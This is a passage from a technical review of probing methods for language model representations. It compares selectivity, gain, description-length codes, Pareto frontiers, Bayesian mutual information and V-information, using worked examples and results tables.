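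When two probes use the same representation, a difference in their control accuracy comes from the probes, so researchers can still use selectivity to compare probes on one layer. Across layers or networks, a difference can arise because one representation makes words easier to identify. Even Li and colleagues' comparison of the linear probe and the MLP mixes the two causes, since only the MLP had access to all the layers.

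*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. ELMo's second layer is a counterexample to any simple version of this rule. A linear probe tags real words slightly less accurately from the second layer than from the first, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher there because the random labels are harder to learn. The review's interpretation of low selectivity is sounder, since it says only that we cannot tell what the probe has exploited.

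### Are selectivity and gain equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz defended the distinction between a representation rich in information and a probe that has learned its task. In the formula for cross-entropy, the first corresponds to the mutual information and the second to the KL divergence. They also claimed that the dispute about baselines hardly matters, because selectivity and gain have almost the same error.

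Their argument uses cross-entropy in place of accuracy. Let *C* be the control label of a word, *T* its real tag and *R* its representation. The formula for cross-entropy applies to both tasks:

real cross-entropy = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*;*R*) + KL

control cross-entropy = *H*(*C*) − *I*(*C*;*R*) + KL of the control probe.

A selective probe has a low cross-entropy on the real task and a high one on the control task, so selectivity in bits is the control cross-entropy minus the real one:

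selectivity in bits = *I*(*T*;*R*) − *I*(*C*;*R*) + *H*(*C*) − *H*(*T*) + KL of the control probe − KL.

The entropies of the two sets of labels are fixed, so together they contribute a constant. Zhu and Rudzicz then assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, which makes *I*(*C*;*R*) zero. The remaining terms are this constant, the mutual information between the representation and the real tags, and the difference between the two probes' KL divergences. The estimated gain also differs from the true gain by the difference between the KL divergences of the baseline probe and the main probe. In both cases, the error is small if the two probes have learned their tasks about equally well.

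The independence assumption does not hold for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Each task assigns one fixed label to each word type, so anyone who can identify the word from its vector and has the table of labels knows the control label. If the vector always determines the word, the representation also determines the control label, and *I*(*C*;*R*) equals the entropy *H*(*C*) instead of zero.

To illustrate the size of the difference, suppose that the probes are perfect, so their KL divergences are zero, and that the real tags and the control labels each have an entropy of 3.6 bits. If the representation leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the real tag, its mutual information with the tag is 3.4 bits.

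| How the control labels are drawn | Control cross-entropy | Real cross-entropy | Selectivity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new random label for every token | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| One random label for each word type | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Selectivity equals the mutual information, as Zhu and Rudzicz claim, when every token gets a new label. But if each word type has one fixed label, a perfect probe memorises all the labels and makes no errors on the control task, so selectivity no longer measures the mutual information.

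If we drop the assumption and let the vectors identify the words, the formula becomes

selectivity in bits = KL of the control probe − KL − *H*(*T*|*R*).

The control cross-entropy now consists entirely of the control probe's KL divergence, which measures how far the probe is from having learned the table of random labels. Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure this, so the corrected derivation supports their interpretation of the control task. It also explains why selectivity is not a measure of information. Selectivity is high when the random labels are hard to learn from a representation and the real ones are easy.

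Independent labels would make the control task pointless. Every well-trained probe would do equally badly on it, so subtracting the probes' real cross-entropy from their nearly constant control cross-entropy would rank them by the real cross-entropy alone. Pimentel and colleagues recommend this ranking, which needs no control task.

In an appendix, Zhu and Rudzicz reach the stronger conclusion that the errors of the two criteria differ only by irrelevant terms, by also assuming that the stripped representation is independent of the real tags. But the control functions that Pimentel and colleagues used keep the word's identity, which predicts its tag very well. In English, the fastText vectors reduced the uncertainty about the tag from 3.61 bits to 0.39. The argument therefore applies to a pair of idealised baselines that neither side proposed.

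The version Zhu and Rudzicz published at the EMNLP conference in November 2020 contains the same derivation. They describe the control labels in their experiments as "drawn from a uniform random sample once before all experiments", but do not specify whether they drew one label per word type or one per token. If they drew one per type, as Hewitt and Liang did, the derivation does not apply to their experiments. If they drew one per token, the derivation applies, but their experiments did not use the control task in dispute.

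### How closely do the two criteria agree?

Zhu and Rudzicz tested their claim on part-of-speech tagging with multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish. They tried more than 10,000 combinations of settings such as probe size, learning rate, weight decay and training length. For each combination, they trained probes on the real task, on the control task and on random vectors for the words, then computed selectivity from the accuracies and gain from the cross-entropies.

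They compared the resulting rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They also computed selectivity from cross-entropies and gain from accuracies, and compared each with its original version.

| Language | Selectivity and gain | Two versions of selectivity | Two versions of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
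| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Zhu and Rudzicz state in their abstract that the two criteria "highly agree". Their reason is that selectivity and gain correlate about as well as accuracy and cross-entropy do within one criterion, which they call a strong baseline. But all these correlations are weak. With a correlation of 0.16, two criteria typically put a random pair of settings in the same order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the orderings were unrelated. The correlations are unlikely to be due to chance because there are so many settings, but a researcher who chose a probe by selectivity would learn very little about how it ranked by gain.

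The results from the weak baselines suggest that the choice between subtracting accuracies and subtracting cross-entropies greatly affects which probes look selective. Most published selectivities use accuracy, so even a sound derivation about cross-entropies would have little bearing on them.

The two criteria did agree on some rules of thumb. Under both, stopping training before 24,000 steps hurt and a small weight decay helped. Smaller probes were generally better, although without weight decay a hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than none. On ELMo, by contrast, linear probes had been the most selective. For several of these comparisons, Zhu and Rudzicz plotted only the results from the best learning rate, while the correlations cover every setting. The criteria may therefore agree on broad trends among well-trained probes but still rank most individual settings differently.

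Zhu and Rudzicz also use gain for a purpose that Pimentel and colleagues did not intend. In the original method, the researcher looks for the best possible probe for BERT's vectors and, separately, the best possible probe for the word vectors, so that the gain describes the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz instead use the same settings for both probes and rank the settings by the difference between the two results, so a setting can rank highly because it does badly on the word vectors. There is some reason to reward a probe for doing badly on a control task, since the labels are random, but there is no reason to prefer a probe that fails to predict real tags from real words.

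### Which criterion suits which question?

Whether memorising should count against a probe depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose an engineer has tried to remove all information about gender from a set of vectors and wants to check that none is left. A selective probe could miss information that a larger one would find, falsely reassuring the engineer. The engineer should therefore use the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on new text, however much it memorises. If that probe succeeds, the information is still there, but its failure wouldn't prove the information is gone, since a better probe might find it.

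Gain is useful more narrowly for estimating how much the context adds to what can be predicted about a tag from the word alone. For that comparison, both probes should be as good as possible, and neither should be penalised for memorising.

Selectivity is most useful when two probes have similar accuracy on the same vectors and the researcher wants to explain that accuracy, as with the linear and MLP tagging probes on ELMo's first layer. The control score can also be worth reporting by itself because it measures how easily a given probe can identify words at each layer.

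Choosing a probe is hard when the more accurate one is also less selective, as on dependency edges. Pimentel and colleagues would choose MLP-2 without further conditions. Hewitt and Liang also accept that one might use an MLP there to find non-linear features, but they would consider selectivity when choosing its settings. They therefore disagree more about how to interpret the probe's score than about which probe to use.

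Pimentel and colleagues also accept one argument for simple probes, which they credit to Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez. A simple probe may reveal how the information is structured, and in particular whether downstream processing can easily use it. They think many researchers who prefer simple probes have had this in mind all along. Selectivity addresses that concern only indirectly, by comparing the real task with one that is hard for another reason. Hewitt's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design* (2024), follows its chapter on control tasks with one on "usable information", which aims to measure directly what a probe of limited power can extract.

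## Can the effort of extraction be measured?

Both sides of the dispute accept that a network can make a property easier to extract, but neither side's measure captures this directly. Selectivity depends on how well a probe memorises random labels, and mutual information does not account for effort. Three methods proposed in 2020 and 2021 are meant to measure the effort itself. One counts the bits needed to transmit the labels, another plots a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and the third measures how well a probe can predict after training on a limited number of examples.

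### Sending the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the representations of every word in a text. Alice also has the correct labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The number of bits she needs is the description length, which is shorter when the representations make the labels easier to predict.

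If Alice ignores the representations, she can use a uniform code, which takes log₂ *K* bits per label when there are *K* possible labels. The Penn Treebank's training text has 950,028 words and 45 tags, so this code takes about 5.2 million bits. With a trained probe, she needs far fewer bits, equal to the probe's cross-entropy multiplied by the number of labels she sends.

But Bob does not have the probe, because Alice trained it on labels he has never seen. If she could send it to him without counting its length, she could hide the labels in its weights, and a probe that had memorised everything would look perfect. The description length therefore has to account for the probe, and there are two ways to do this.

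### The variational code

With the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels. Voita and Titov's default probe, an MLP-2 with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, has about two million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights alone would take more than ten times as many bits as the uniform code. But many weights can change a little without affecting the predictions, so Alice can send them with less precision.

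Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution that expresses which weights they expect. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that have to be precise and wide for the others. With *xᵢ* for the representation of word *i* and *yᵢ* for its label,

variational code = KL(β‖α) − average of Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ*|*xᵢ*), where the average is over probes with weights drawn from β.

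The KL divergence is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the rest of the sum is the number needed to encode the labels. Suppose the prior for a weight is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If β is also centred on zero and has a standard deviation of 0.5, encoding the weight takes about 0.5 bits. Narrowing β to 0.01 raises this to 5.9 bits. Training minimises the whole sum, so a weight becomes precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours switching off whole units, so their training also removes parts the probe doesn't need.

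### The online code

With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both of them then train the same probe on this block, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at labels *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* labels,

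online code = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*_θᵢ(labels *tᵢ* + 1 to *tᵢ*₊₁ | their representations), summed over *i* from 1 to *S* − 1.

The invented example below has 100 labels and four classes, so the uniform code takes 2 bits per label.

| Labels | Real task, bits per label | Total | Control task, bits per label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 11–40 | 0.5 | 15 | 1.8 | 54 |
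| 41–100 | 0.2 | 12 | 1.2 | 72 |
| All | | 47 | | 146 |

After ten examples, the probe on the real task predicts well, and the whole transmission takes 47 bits, compared with 200 for the uniform code. On the control task, the probe has to learn each word's label separately, so its early predictions are poor and the total is 146 bits. These totals reflect how hard the probe is to learn, because a probe that needs many examples uses more bits per label while it is learning.

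Voita and Titov separate out the probe's share of the total code length by training a final probe on all the labels and subtracting the number of bits it takes to encode the labels with that probe. If the final probes in the example encoded the real labels in 12 bits and the control labels in 40, the probe's share would be 35 bits on the real task and 106 on the control task. Finzi and colleagues use nearly the same subtraction as a quick estimate of "epiplexity", their measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They take the area under a model's loss curve and above its final loss. They aim to choose training data for new models, though, rather than to judge representations.

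### ELMo's tags again

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with the MLP-2 probe, one of the least selective in the original study. They also included layer 0, which consists of ELMo's context-independent word vectors. Accuracies are in per cent and code lengths in kilobits. Each cell gives the result for the real task, then the control task.

| Layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
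|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the description length is 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. Voita and Titov comment that description length is correct here and accuracy is not. But accuracy is also correct, because it reflects that each word has only one control tag, while many words have several real ones. Description length also measures the effort needed to reach that accuracy.

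A rough calculation shows why the control tags take so many bits to encode. Independent random tags cannot be compressed, so any code must in effect contain the table of words and tags. The corpus has about 51,500 word types and each tag takes at most 5.5 bits, so the table needs at most about 280 kilobits, close to the 267 measured on layer 0. If ELMo's word vectors only identified words, the real tags would need a comparable table, plus extra bits for ambiguous words. They need much less, which suggests that the vectors already group words by part of speech.

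Pruning supports the same conclusion. The probes started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the table shows how many of each remained after pruning.

| Layer | Inputs and hidden units, real task | Inputs and hidden units, control task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

Hewitt and Liang had to choose their small hidden layers by hand, but here the probe's size is a by-product of training.

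Description length and selectivity also rank the layers differently for parts of speech. Linear and MLP probes were both more selective on layer 2, but the code for the real tags is about 20% shorter on layer 1. These results are compatible because selectivity is higher on layer 2 largely because words are harder to identify there, while making words easy to identify shortens the code if it helps predict the tags. So the tags are easier to learn from layer 1, at least for this probe, but we don't know whether that is because layer 1 represents grammar better.

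### How stable are the results?

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0 of the model, eight of the probes were more accurate on the control task than on the real one, and the two with 50 units were less accurate. The control task had the longer code with every probe.

This shows that the order of the two code lengths is stable, but not that the lengths themselves are. The online code for layer 0's real tags varied only from 163 to 173 kilobits, but for the control tags it ranged from 275 to 438. Accuracy on the real tags hardly varied either (93.5% to 93.7%). The instability that Voita and Titov attribute to accuracy thus came from the control task, where code lengths varied too. All ten probes were MLPs, so the experiment didn't test whether a linear probe would give similar lengths.

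Results across random seeds are better evidence for using description length. With one of five seeds, the probe tagged 97.48% of words correctly on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it scored 97.38% and 97.48%, which reversed the order of the layers. The description lengths of the two layers stayed well apart with all five seeds. Description length is therefore a more reliable way to compare two layers with nearly equal accuracy.

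Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a random encoder on seven tasks, from tagging to coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing). As in Hewitt and Liang's baseline, the random encoder kept ELMo's word vectors. For tagging from layer 1, the probe reached 97.8% accuracy with a 192-kilobit online code on ELMo, and 95.7% with a 294-kilobit code on the random encoder. Voita and Titov argue that code length reveals a difference that accuracy hides. But the accuracies also show the difference if one counts errors, since the random encoder's probe made nearly twice as many, while its code was only about 50% longer.

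Voita and Titov also report that the two codes agree and that the random encoder's codes are longer, as expected. Most of their results fit this description, but coreference on layer 2 does not. The variational code was 56.8 kilobits for ELMo and 54.3 for the random encoder, while the online code was 55 for ELMo and 65 for the random encoder. A researcher using only the variational code would conclude that training made coreference slightly harder to extract. Voita and Titov recommend choosing between the codes by convenience, since the variational code reveals the pruned probe and the online code works with any ordinary probe, but the coreference result is a reason to compute both when the lengths are close.

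In another test, *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied the online code to versions of CoVe, a network trained to translate, that differed in how well they translated. It probed them for phrases such as noun phrases. Better versions generally had shorter codes, but code length did not distinguish versions with losses between 1.9 and 2.5. The usual probe score failed to distinguish versions only over a narrower range, so code length can be less sensitive than that score to some differences between networks. The paper also notes that the method needs labels from a fixed list, which ruled out using it with a probe that predicts distances in a sentence's grammatical tree.

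### The amount of data changes the answer

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show that description length can rank two representations differently depending on how much labelled data the researcher has. They plot a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples, and compute the competing measures from this curve.

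| Measure | What it reads from the curve |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | its height at the size of the dataset |
| Mutual information | its height with unlimited data |
| Online code | the area under it up to the size of the dataset |
| Surplus description length | the area above a chosen tolerance |
| ε sample complexity | the number of examples needed to reach the tolerance |

The main example uses strings of zeros and ones. The label of a string is 0 or 1 depending on whether the number of ones in a set of secret positions is even or odd. One representation is the correct label, flipped at random in a fixed share of cases. The other is the raw string. A probe can use the noisy label immediately but can never remove the noise. With the raw string, a suitable probe is no better than chance until it has trained on about as many examples as the string has positions. It can then solve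 for the secret positions and make no more errors.

Suppose the strings have 100 positions and the noisy label is wrong 10% of the time. The description length for the noisy label then grows by 0.47 bits per example, however much data there is. For the raw string, it grows by 1 bit for each of roughly the first 100 examples and then stops growing. With 50 examples, the description lengths are about 23 bits for the noisy label and 50 for the raw string. With 1,000, they are about 470 and 100. The raw string's description length becomes the shorter one at a little over 200 examples, although neither representation has changed. Whitney and colleagues also found on real data that rankings depend on the size of the dataset.

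They propose that the researcher decide in advance what loss counts as solving the task. In the earlier example with 100 labels, suppose the tolerance is 0.2 bits. The surplus over that tolerance is 1.8 bits for each of the first 10 real labels and 0.3 bits for each of the next 30, or 27 bits in total. Another 900 labels at 0.2 bits each would leave the surplus unchanged but raise the online code from 47 bits to 227. On the control task, the probe has not yet reached the tolerance, so there is too little data for a result, although description length would still give a number.

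The tolerance is needed to keep the surplus bounded. Whitney and colleagues first define the surplus relative to the lowest possible loss and say that it stays bounded as the data grows. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* shows that this surplus grows without limit if the probe's weights can take any value, because each new example still improves them slightly. If the tolerance is set above the lowest possible loss, the surplus stops growing once the probe's loss reaches the tolerance.

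### Description length in recent work

Researchers still use the online code, often for its claimed stability. For example, *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description length because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description length probe in testing methods that highlight which parts of a text a language model relied on.

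*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) looks for features of speech sounds in models that inflect words. To compare languages with datasets of different sizes, it uses a compression score, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the online code. The score still depends on dataset size. In the example with 100 labels, it is 200/47, or 4.3. With 900 more labels at 0.2 bits each, it is 2,000/227, or 8.8. The larger dataset gets the better score even if the representations are equally good, because the extra bits needed while the probe is learning are spread over more labels. A fair comparison between languages would use the same number of labels for each.

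*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) also combines description length with control tasks, to probe Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. It updates one probe continuously, mixing in older examples, instead of retraining the probe for each block. By its criterion, a selective probe should shorten the code for the real labels but leave the code for the control labels about as long as the uniform code. That would be too strict for Hewitt and Liang's control task, where each word type keeps its random tag. Once the probe has learned a word's tag, encoding it again takes almost no bits, so Voita and Titov's MLP compressed the random tags on layer 0 to about a nineteenth of the uniform code. For control tasks like this one, researchers should expect the control labels to need a longer code than the real labels but still to be compressible.

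### Accuracy against complexity

Description length combines a probe's complexity and its errors into one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, measure the two separately. They train many probes on a representation and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal probes together form the representation's frontier. If one representation's frontier is higher than another's at every level of complexity, that representation is better no matter how simple a probe should be. If the frontiers cross, which representation is better depends on the complexity one allows.

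The Pareto hypervolume, which is the area under the frontier, summarises the frontier in a single number. It requires an upper limit on complexity, because the area could otherwise grow indefinitely. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues recommend showing it only alongside the curves.

For linear probes, they measure complexity in two ways. One is the rank of the probe's matrix, which Hewitt and Liang had also restricted. The other is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. During training, they add the nuclear norm times a constant λ to the loss. A larger λ gives a simpler but usually less accurate probe.

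These measures can't be used to compare linear probes with MLPs, so Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues also measure how well a probe can memorise. They shuffle the labels among the word tokens, train the probe on them and record its accuracy on the same text. In another version, they also shuffle the words so that the probe can't use the structure of real sentences. Unlike a control task, this test gives two occurrences of the same word unrelated labels, so it measures overfitting to single examples rather than memorisation of word types.

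### Why simple probes favour bare words

If representations were judged only by how well they work with very simple probes, a useless one would come out best. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues found that under the tightest limits on the nuclear norm, probes were most accurate on one-hot vectors, which have a separate coordinate for each word type and carry no other information. They explain that the word itself is the most important clue in tagging, and that a very simple probe can't use much more than that. One-hot vectors make the word as easy to read as possible. Looking up each word's most frequent tag was 86% accurate in English and 72% in Marathi.

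The explanation is plausible, but the way they measured complexity also favours one-hot vectors. They kept all other representations fixed, but in the one-hot case they trained a vector for each word together with the probe. The penalty, as they define it, covers only the probe's matrix. If training makes the word vectors ten times larger and the matrix ten times smaller, the predictions stay the same but the measured complexity falls by nine tenths. The probe on one-hot vectors could therefore store much of what it learned in the word vectors, which the penalty leaves out.

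The general warning still holds. For example, Alain and Bengio's linear probes measure how easy a property is to extract, but a property can be easy to extract just because the word is easy to identify.

### A harder task

On tagging, the frontiers were nearly flat. Probes with little capacity to memorise were about as accurate as larger ones, and BERT was hardly better than fastText. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues conclude that such tasks are too easy to show what BERT has learned. They propose full dependency parsing instead, in which the probe must find the head of every word in a sentence. They used a simplified version of an existing parser, without the LSTM that would have let the parser itself process the context.

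The table gives Pareto hypervolumes for parsing, with complexity measured by shuffled labels. The random vectors give each word type fixed arbitrary numbers.

| Language | Random vectors | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT leads fastText by 0.17 in English, compared with 0.04 on tagging. It also leads in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi, which has by far the smallest corpus, fastText is slightly better. The results support the claim that BERT makes sentence structure much easier to extract than fixed word vectors do, given enough annotated text to train the probe.

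The measure may understate BERT's lead. FastText gives every occurrence of "the" the same vector, so a probe has to give them all the same tag and cannot memorise labels shuffled among them. BERT's vectors differ between occurrences, so the same probe can memorise more and counts as more complex. Parsing probes, which compare pairs of words, have the same limitation with fastText when a pair recurs. The measure therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, as selectivity does.

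### Does the prior decide the result?

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object that description length depends on the chosen prior. They write that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour probes that nobody would consider simple. With the bell curve from the earlier example as the prior, a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 takes 5.9 bits to encode if the prior's standard deviation is 1, but 9.2 bits if it is 10. For a probe with 1,000 such weights, the wider prior adds about 3,300 bits. A probe with fewer precise weights could then have the shorter code, even if it makes more errors.

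Statisticians have long discussed this charge of arbitrariness. In *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, Grünwald (2004) accepts it for crude codes, which let the researcher describe a hypothesis in any way, but argues that refined versions leave nothing arbitrary when the number of models is finite and a certain optimal code exists for them. This defence doesn't help much with neural probes, because the researcher must still choose a prior for the variational code.

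The online code has no explicit prior over weights. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues acknowledge that it allows comparisons between any kinds of probe, because it depends only on their predictions. But those predictions depend on the probe's design, its starting weights and the order of the examples, which determine what the probe learns quickly. The measures that Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues propose involve similar choices, and they call the measurement of complexity "a very open problem". It is sensible to report the choice and check whether a ranking holds under a different one, as Voita and Titov did for the size of the hidden layers but not for the prior.

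### An agent that has to learn

Pimentel and Cotterell went back to mutual information in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* and changed the assumption that had caused the trouble. Pimentel and Cotterell replace the ideal reader, who knows all the true probabilities, with a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior and has to learn the probabilities from *N* labelled examples, written **d**. Bayesian mutual information is

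*I*_θ(*R* → *T* | **d**) = *H*_θ(*T* | **d**) − *H*_θ(*T* | *R*, **d**).

Both terms are cross-entropies on new words. For the first, the agent predicts the tag only from how often each tag occurred in the examples. For the second, it also uses the representation. The difference is the number of bits that the representation saves an agent with this much experience.

The data processing inequality does not hold for this quantity, so processing can add information. Pimentel and Cotterell prove this with an agent that receives a number *Y* and has to predict whether a label is 1. The probability depends only on how far *Y* is above or below its mean, which the agent doesn't know. Suppose the mean is 10 and the agent receives 12. It can't tell whether 12 is high or low, so its prediction is uncertain. Subtracting the mean first would give the agent 2, from which it could calculate the correct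 probability, 88% under their formula. An ideal reader would gain nothing from the subtraction because it already knows the mean.

The extra information comes from whoever did the subtraction, because that person had to know the mean. A language model can likewise add information for a probe, because its training on raw text supplies knowledge that the probe would otherwise have to learn from labelled examples. Its vectors can therefore be more informative to the probe than the original sentence, even though an ideal reader would find them equally informative.

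Bayesian mutual information can also be negative, which means that the agent predicts better without the representation. A negative estimate of ordinary mutual information must be an error, but a negative Bayesian value correctly describes an agent that has drawn wrong conclusions from too few examples.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes with up to two hidden layers on 50 different amounts of data, from a single example to a whole corpus. They could not compute a full Bayesian agent for an MLP, so they used the single most probable set of weights, which in practice means training an ordinary probe with a penalty on large weights. The result is a learning curve measured against the frequencies of the tags.

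With very little data for dependency labelling, BERT and similar models had negative values, while fastText had positive ones. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that the agent overfits easily when the vectors have many dimensions and the prior is weak. With more data in English, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made more information available than the other representations. On English tagging, arbitrary word vectors slowly approached fastText. This is expected, because both representations identify the word and differ only in how quickly a probe can learn from them.

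These curves also weaken Pimentel's own argument for harder tasks, made a year earlier in *Pareto Probing*. Tagging is easy for a probe trained on a whole treebank but hard for one trained on few examples, so representations can differ clearly on tagging when the training set is small. Zhang and Bowman found the same in 2018 when they trained their probes on a hundredth of the data.

### What this concedes to simple probes

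Pimentel and Cotterell say that the usual preference for simple probes is consistent with the earlier result that an unlimited probe measures only the information in the sentence. They thereby concede the main point of those who wanted to restrict probes, that ease of extraction is worth measuring and that measuring it requires some restriction on the probe.

They argue that researchers should limit the number of examples rather than the complexity of the probe, because restricting it to linear functions is arbitrary. An MLP is then as acceptable as a linear probe, and researchers can show results across a range of dataset sizes without committing to one. They must still choose the prior and the range of probes, so this approach mostly shifts the arbitrary decision to those choices.

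With unlimited data, the value of Bayesian mutual information depends on whether the agent's probe can represent the true probabilities. If it can, the value approaches ordinary mutual information, and the differences between networks disappear again. If it cannot, as is often the case with a linear probe, the value approaches V-information, the amount of information that this family of probes can extract.

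## What does a representation add beyond the word itself?

A probe with unlimited power would find the same information in every layer of a network, so layers differ only in what a limited probe can find. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built such limits into the definition of information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They called the result V-information, after the family V of predictors that an observer may use. In 2021, Hewitt and colleagues adapted it to probing to measure what a layer adds to the word embedding, the vector that a network assigns to a word before it processes the context.

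### Information that a limited probe can use

The researcher first chooses a family of probes, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy of the tag *T*, given the representation *R*, is the lowest expected cross-entropy that probes in the family can reach:

*H*_V(*T*|*R*) = lowest expected value of −log₂ *q*(*t*|*r*), over all probes *q* in V.

*H*_V(*T*) is the lowest value for probes that receive no information about the word. V-information is the difference:

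*I*_V(*R* → *T*) = *H*_V(*T*) − *H*_V(*T*|*R*).

Xu and colleagues require that a probe can always ignore its input. A linear probe can do this by setting its matrix to zero and using only its constants. The best probe therefore does at least as well as one that ignores the representation, so V-information is never negative.

If the family is unlimited, V-information equals mutual information. An unlimited family includes a probe that outputs the true probabilities. That probe's KL divergence is zero, so its cross-entropy equals the conditional entropy *H*(*T*|*R*). A limited family may not include such a probe. As long as it can reproduce the overall frequencies of the tags, as linear probes can,

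*I*_V(*R* → *T*) = *I*(*T*;*R*) − the lowest KL divergence in V.

Pimentel and colleagues treated the whole KL divergence as an error in estimating mutual information. In V-information, the part that remains even with the best probe in the chosen family is a property of the representation, because it measures how much of the information is in a form the family can't use. Pimentel and colleagues' rule of using the best-scoring probe still applies, but only within that family.

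When the family of probes is limited, computation can create usable information. Take again a network that marks nouns by making exactly one of two coordinates large, and suppose all four combinations of large and small are equally common. The two coordinates together determine whether a word is a noun, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with the answer. But neither coordinate alone is correlated with the answer, so the best linear probe gives both answers a probability of 0.5, and the linear V-information is zero. If the next layer computes a third coordinate that is large only for nouns, the linear V-information rises to 1 bit, but the mutual information stays the same. The data processing inequality therefore does not hold for V-information.

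Xu and colleagues showed this with videos of digits that move by fixed rules. They point out that every pair of frames in such a video has the same mutual information. Yet an image-generating network predicted nearby frames better than distant ones, and that difference was enough to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

### The probe family as a hypothesis

Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. The hypothesis behind a linear family is that weighted sums are enough to read the property. An earlier probe by Hewitt and Christopher Manning was based on a different hypothesis, that distances in a sentence's grammatical tree correspond to squared distances between word vectors after a linear transformation. V-information does not determine which family is right, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately make no claim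 about it. Researchers have to state which family they chose, but the choice is still as arbitrary as before.

A result for one family of classifiers may not hold for another, so a claim that a representation contains no usable information is always relative to a particular family. Xu and colleagues tested methods for removing a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a representation by training it against a network that learns to predict the attribute. On three datasets, the methods worked well against the kind of network used in training but failed against other kinds.

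Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, chose linear probes because a language model's final step, from vector to vocabulary, is also linear. They studied language models that take speech as input, and measured how much information about the speaker's tone of voice a linear probe could extract from a late layer. In the strongest case, the probe extracted 1.49 to 1.75 of the 2 bits needed to tell four emotions apart. It extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 of the 1 bit needed to tell questions from statements.

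This is a better reason to use a linear probe than simplicity alone, but the probe doesn't fully match how the model uses the vector. The model's final step applies one fixed matrix, while the probe learns its own and may use directions in the vector that the model's matrix ignores. If the probed layer is not the last one, later layers can also use information in non-linear form, which a linear probe would miss.

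### Subtracting the baseline or keeping it

Researchers usually measure what a representation adds by training one probe on the representation and another on a baseline *B*, such as the word embedding, and subtracting. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing. With cross-entropy as the score,

baselined result = *H*_V(*T*|*B*) − *H*_V(*T*|*R*).

In conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues instead give the embedding to both probes. One receives the embedding joined to the representation, and the other receives the embedding joined to a list of zeros, which fills the space of the representation without adding information:

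conditional result = *H*_V(*T*|*B*) − *H*_V(*T*|*B*,*R*).

The two methods can disagree even about whether a representation adds anything. Take an invented language in which nouns and verbs are equally common. Nine tenths of its word tokens belong to types with only one possible tag, and the rest belong to types like "love", which are nouns half of the time. Suppose the representation marks every occurrence of an ambiguous word as a noun or a verb but is blank for all other words. If a linear probe can identify each word from its embedding, the results are:

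| Input to the probe | Uncertainty left (bits) | V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| Embedding and zeros | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Representation alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Embedding and representation | 0 | 1.0 |

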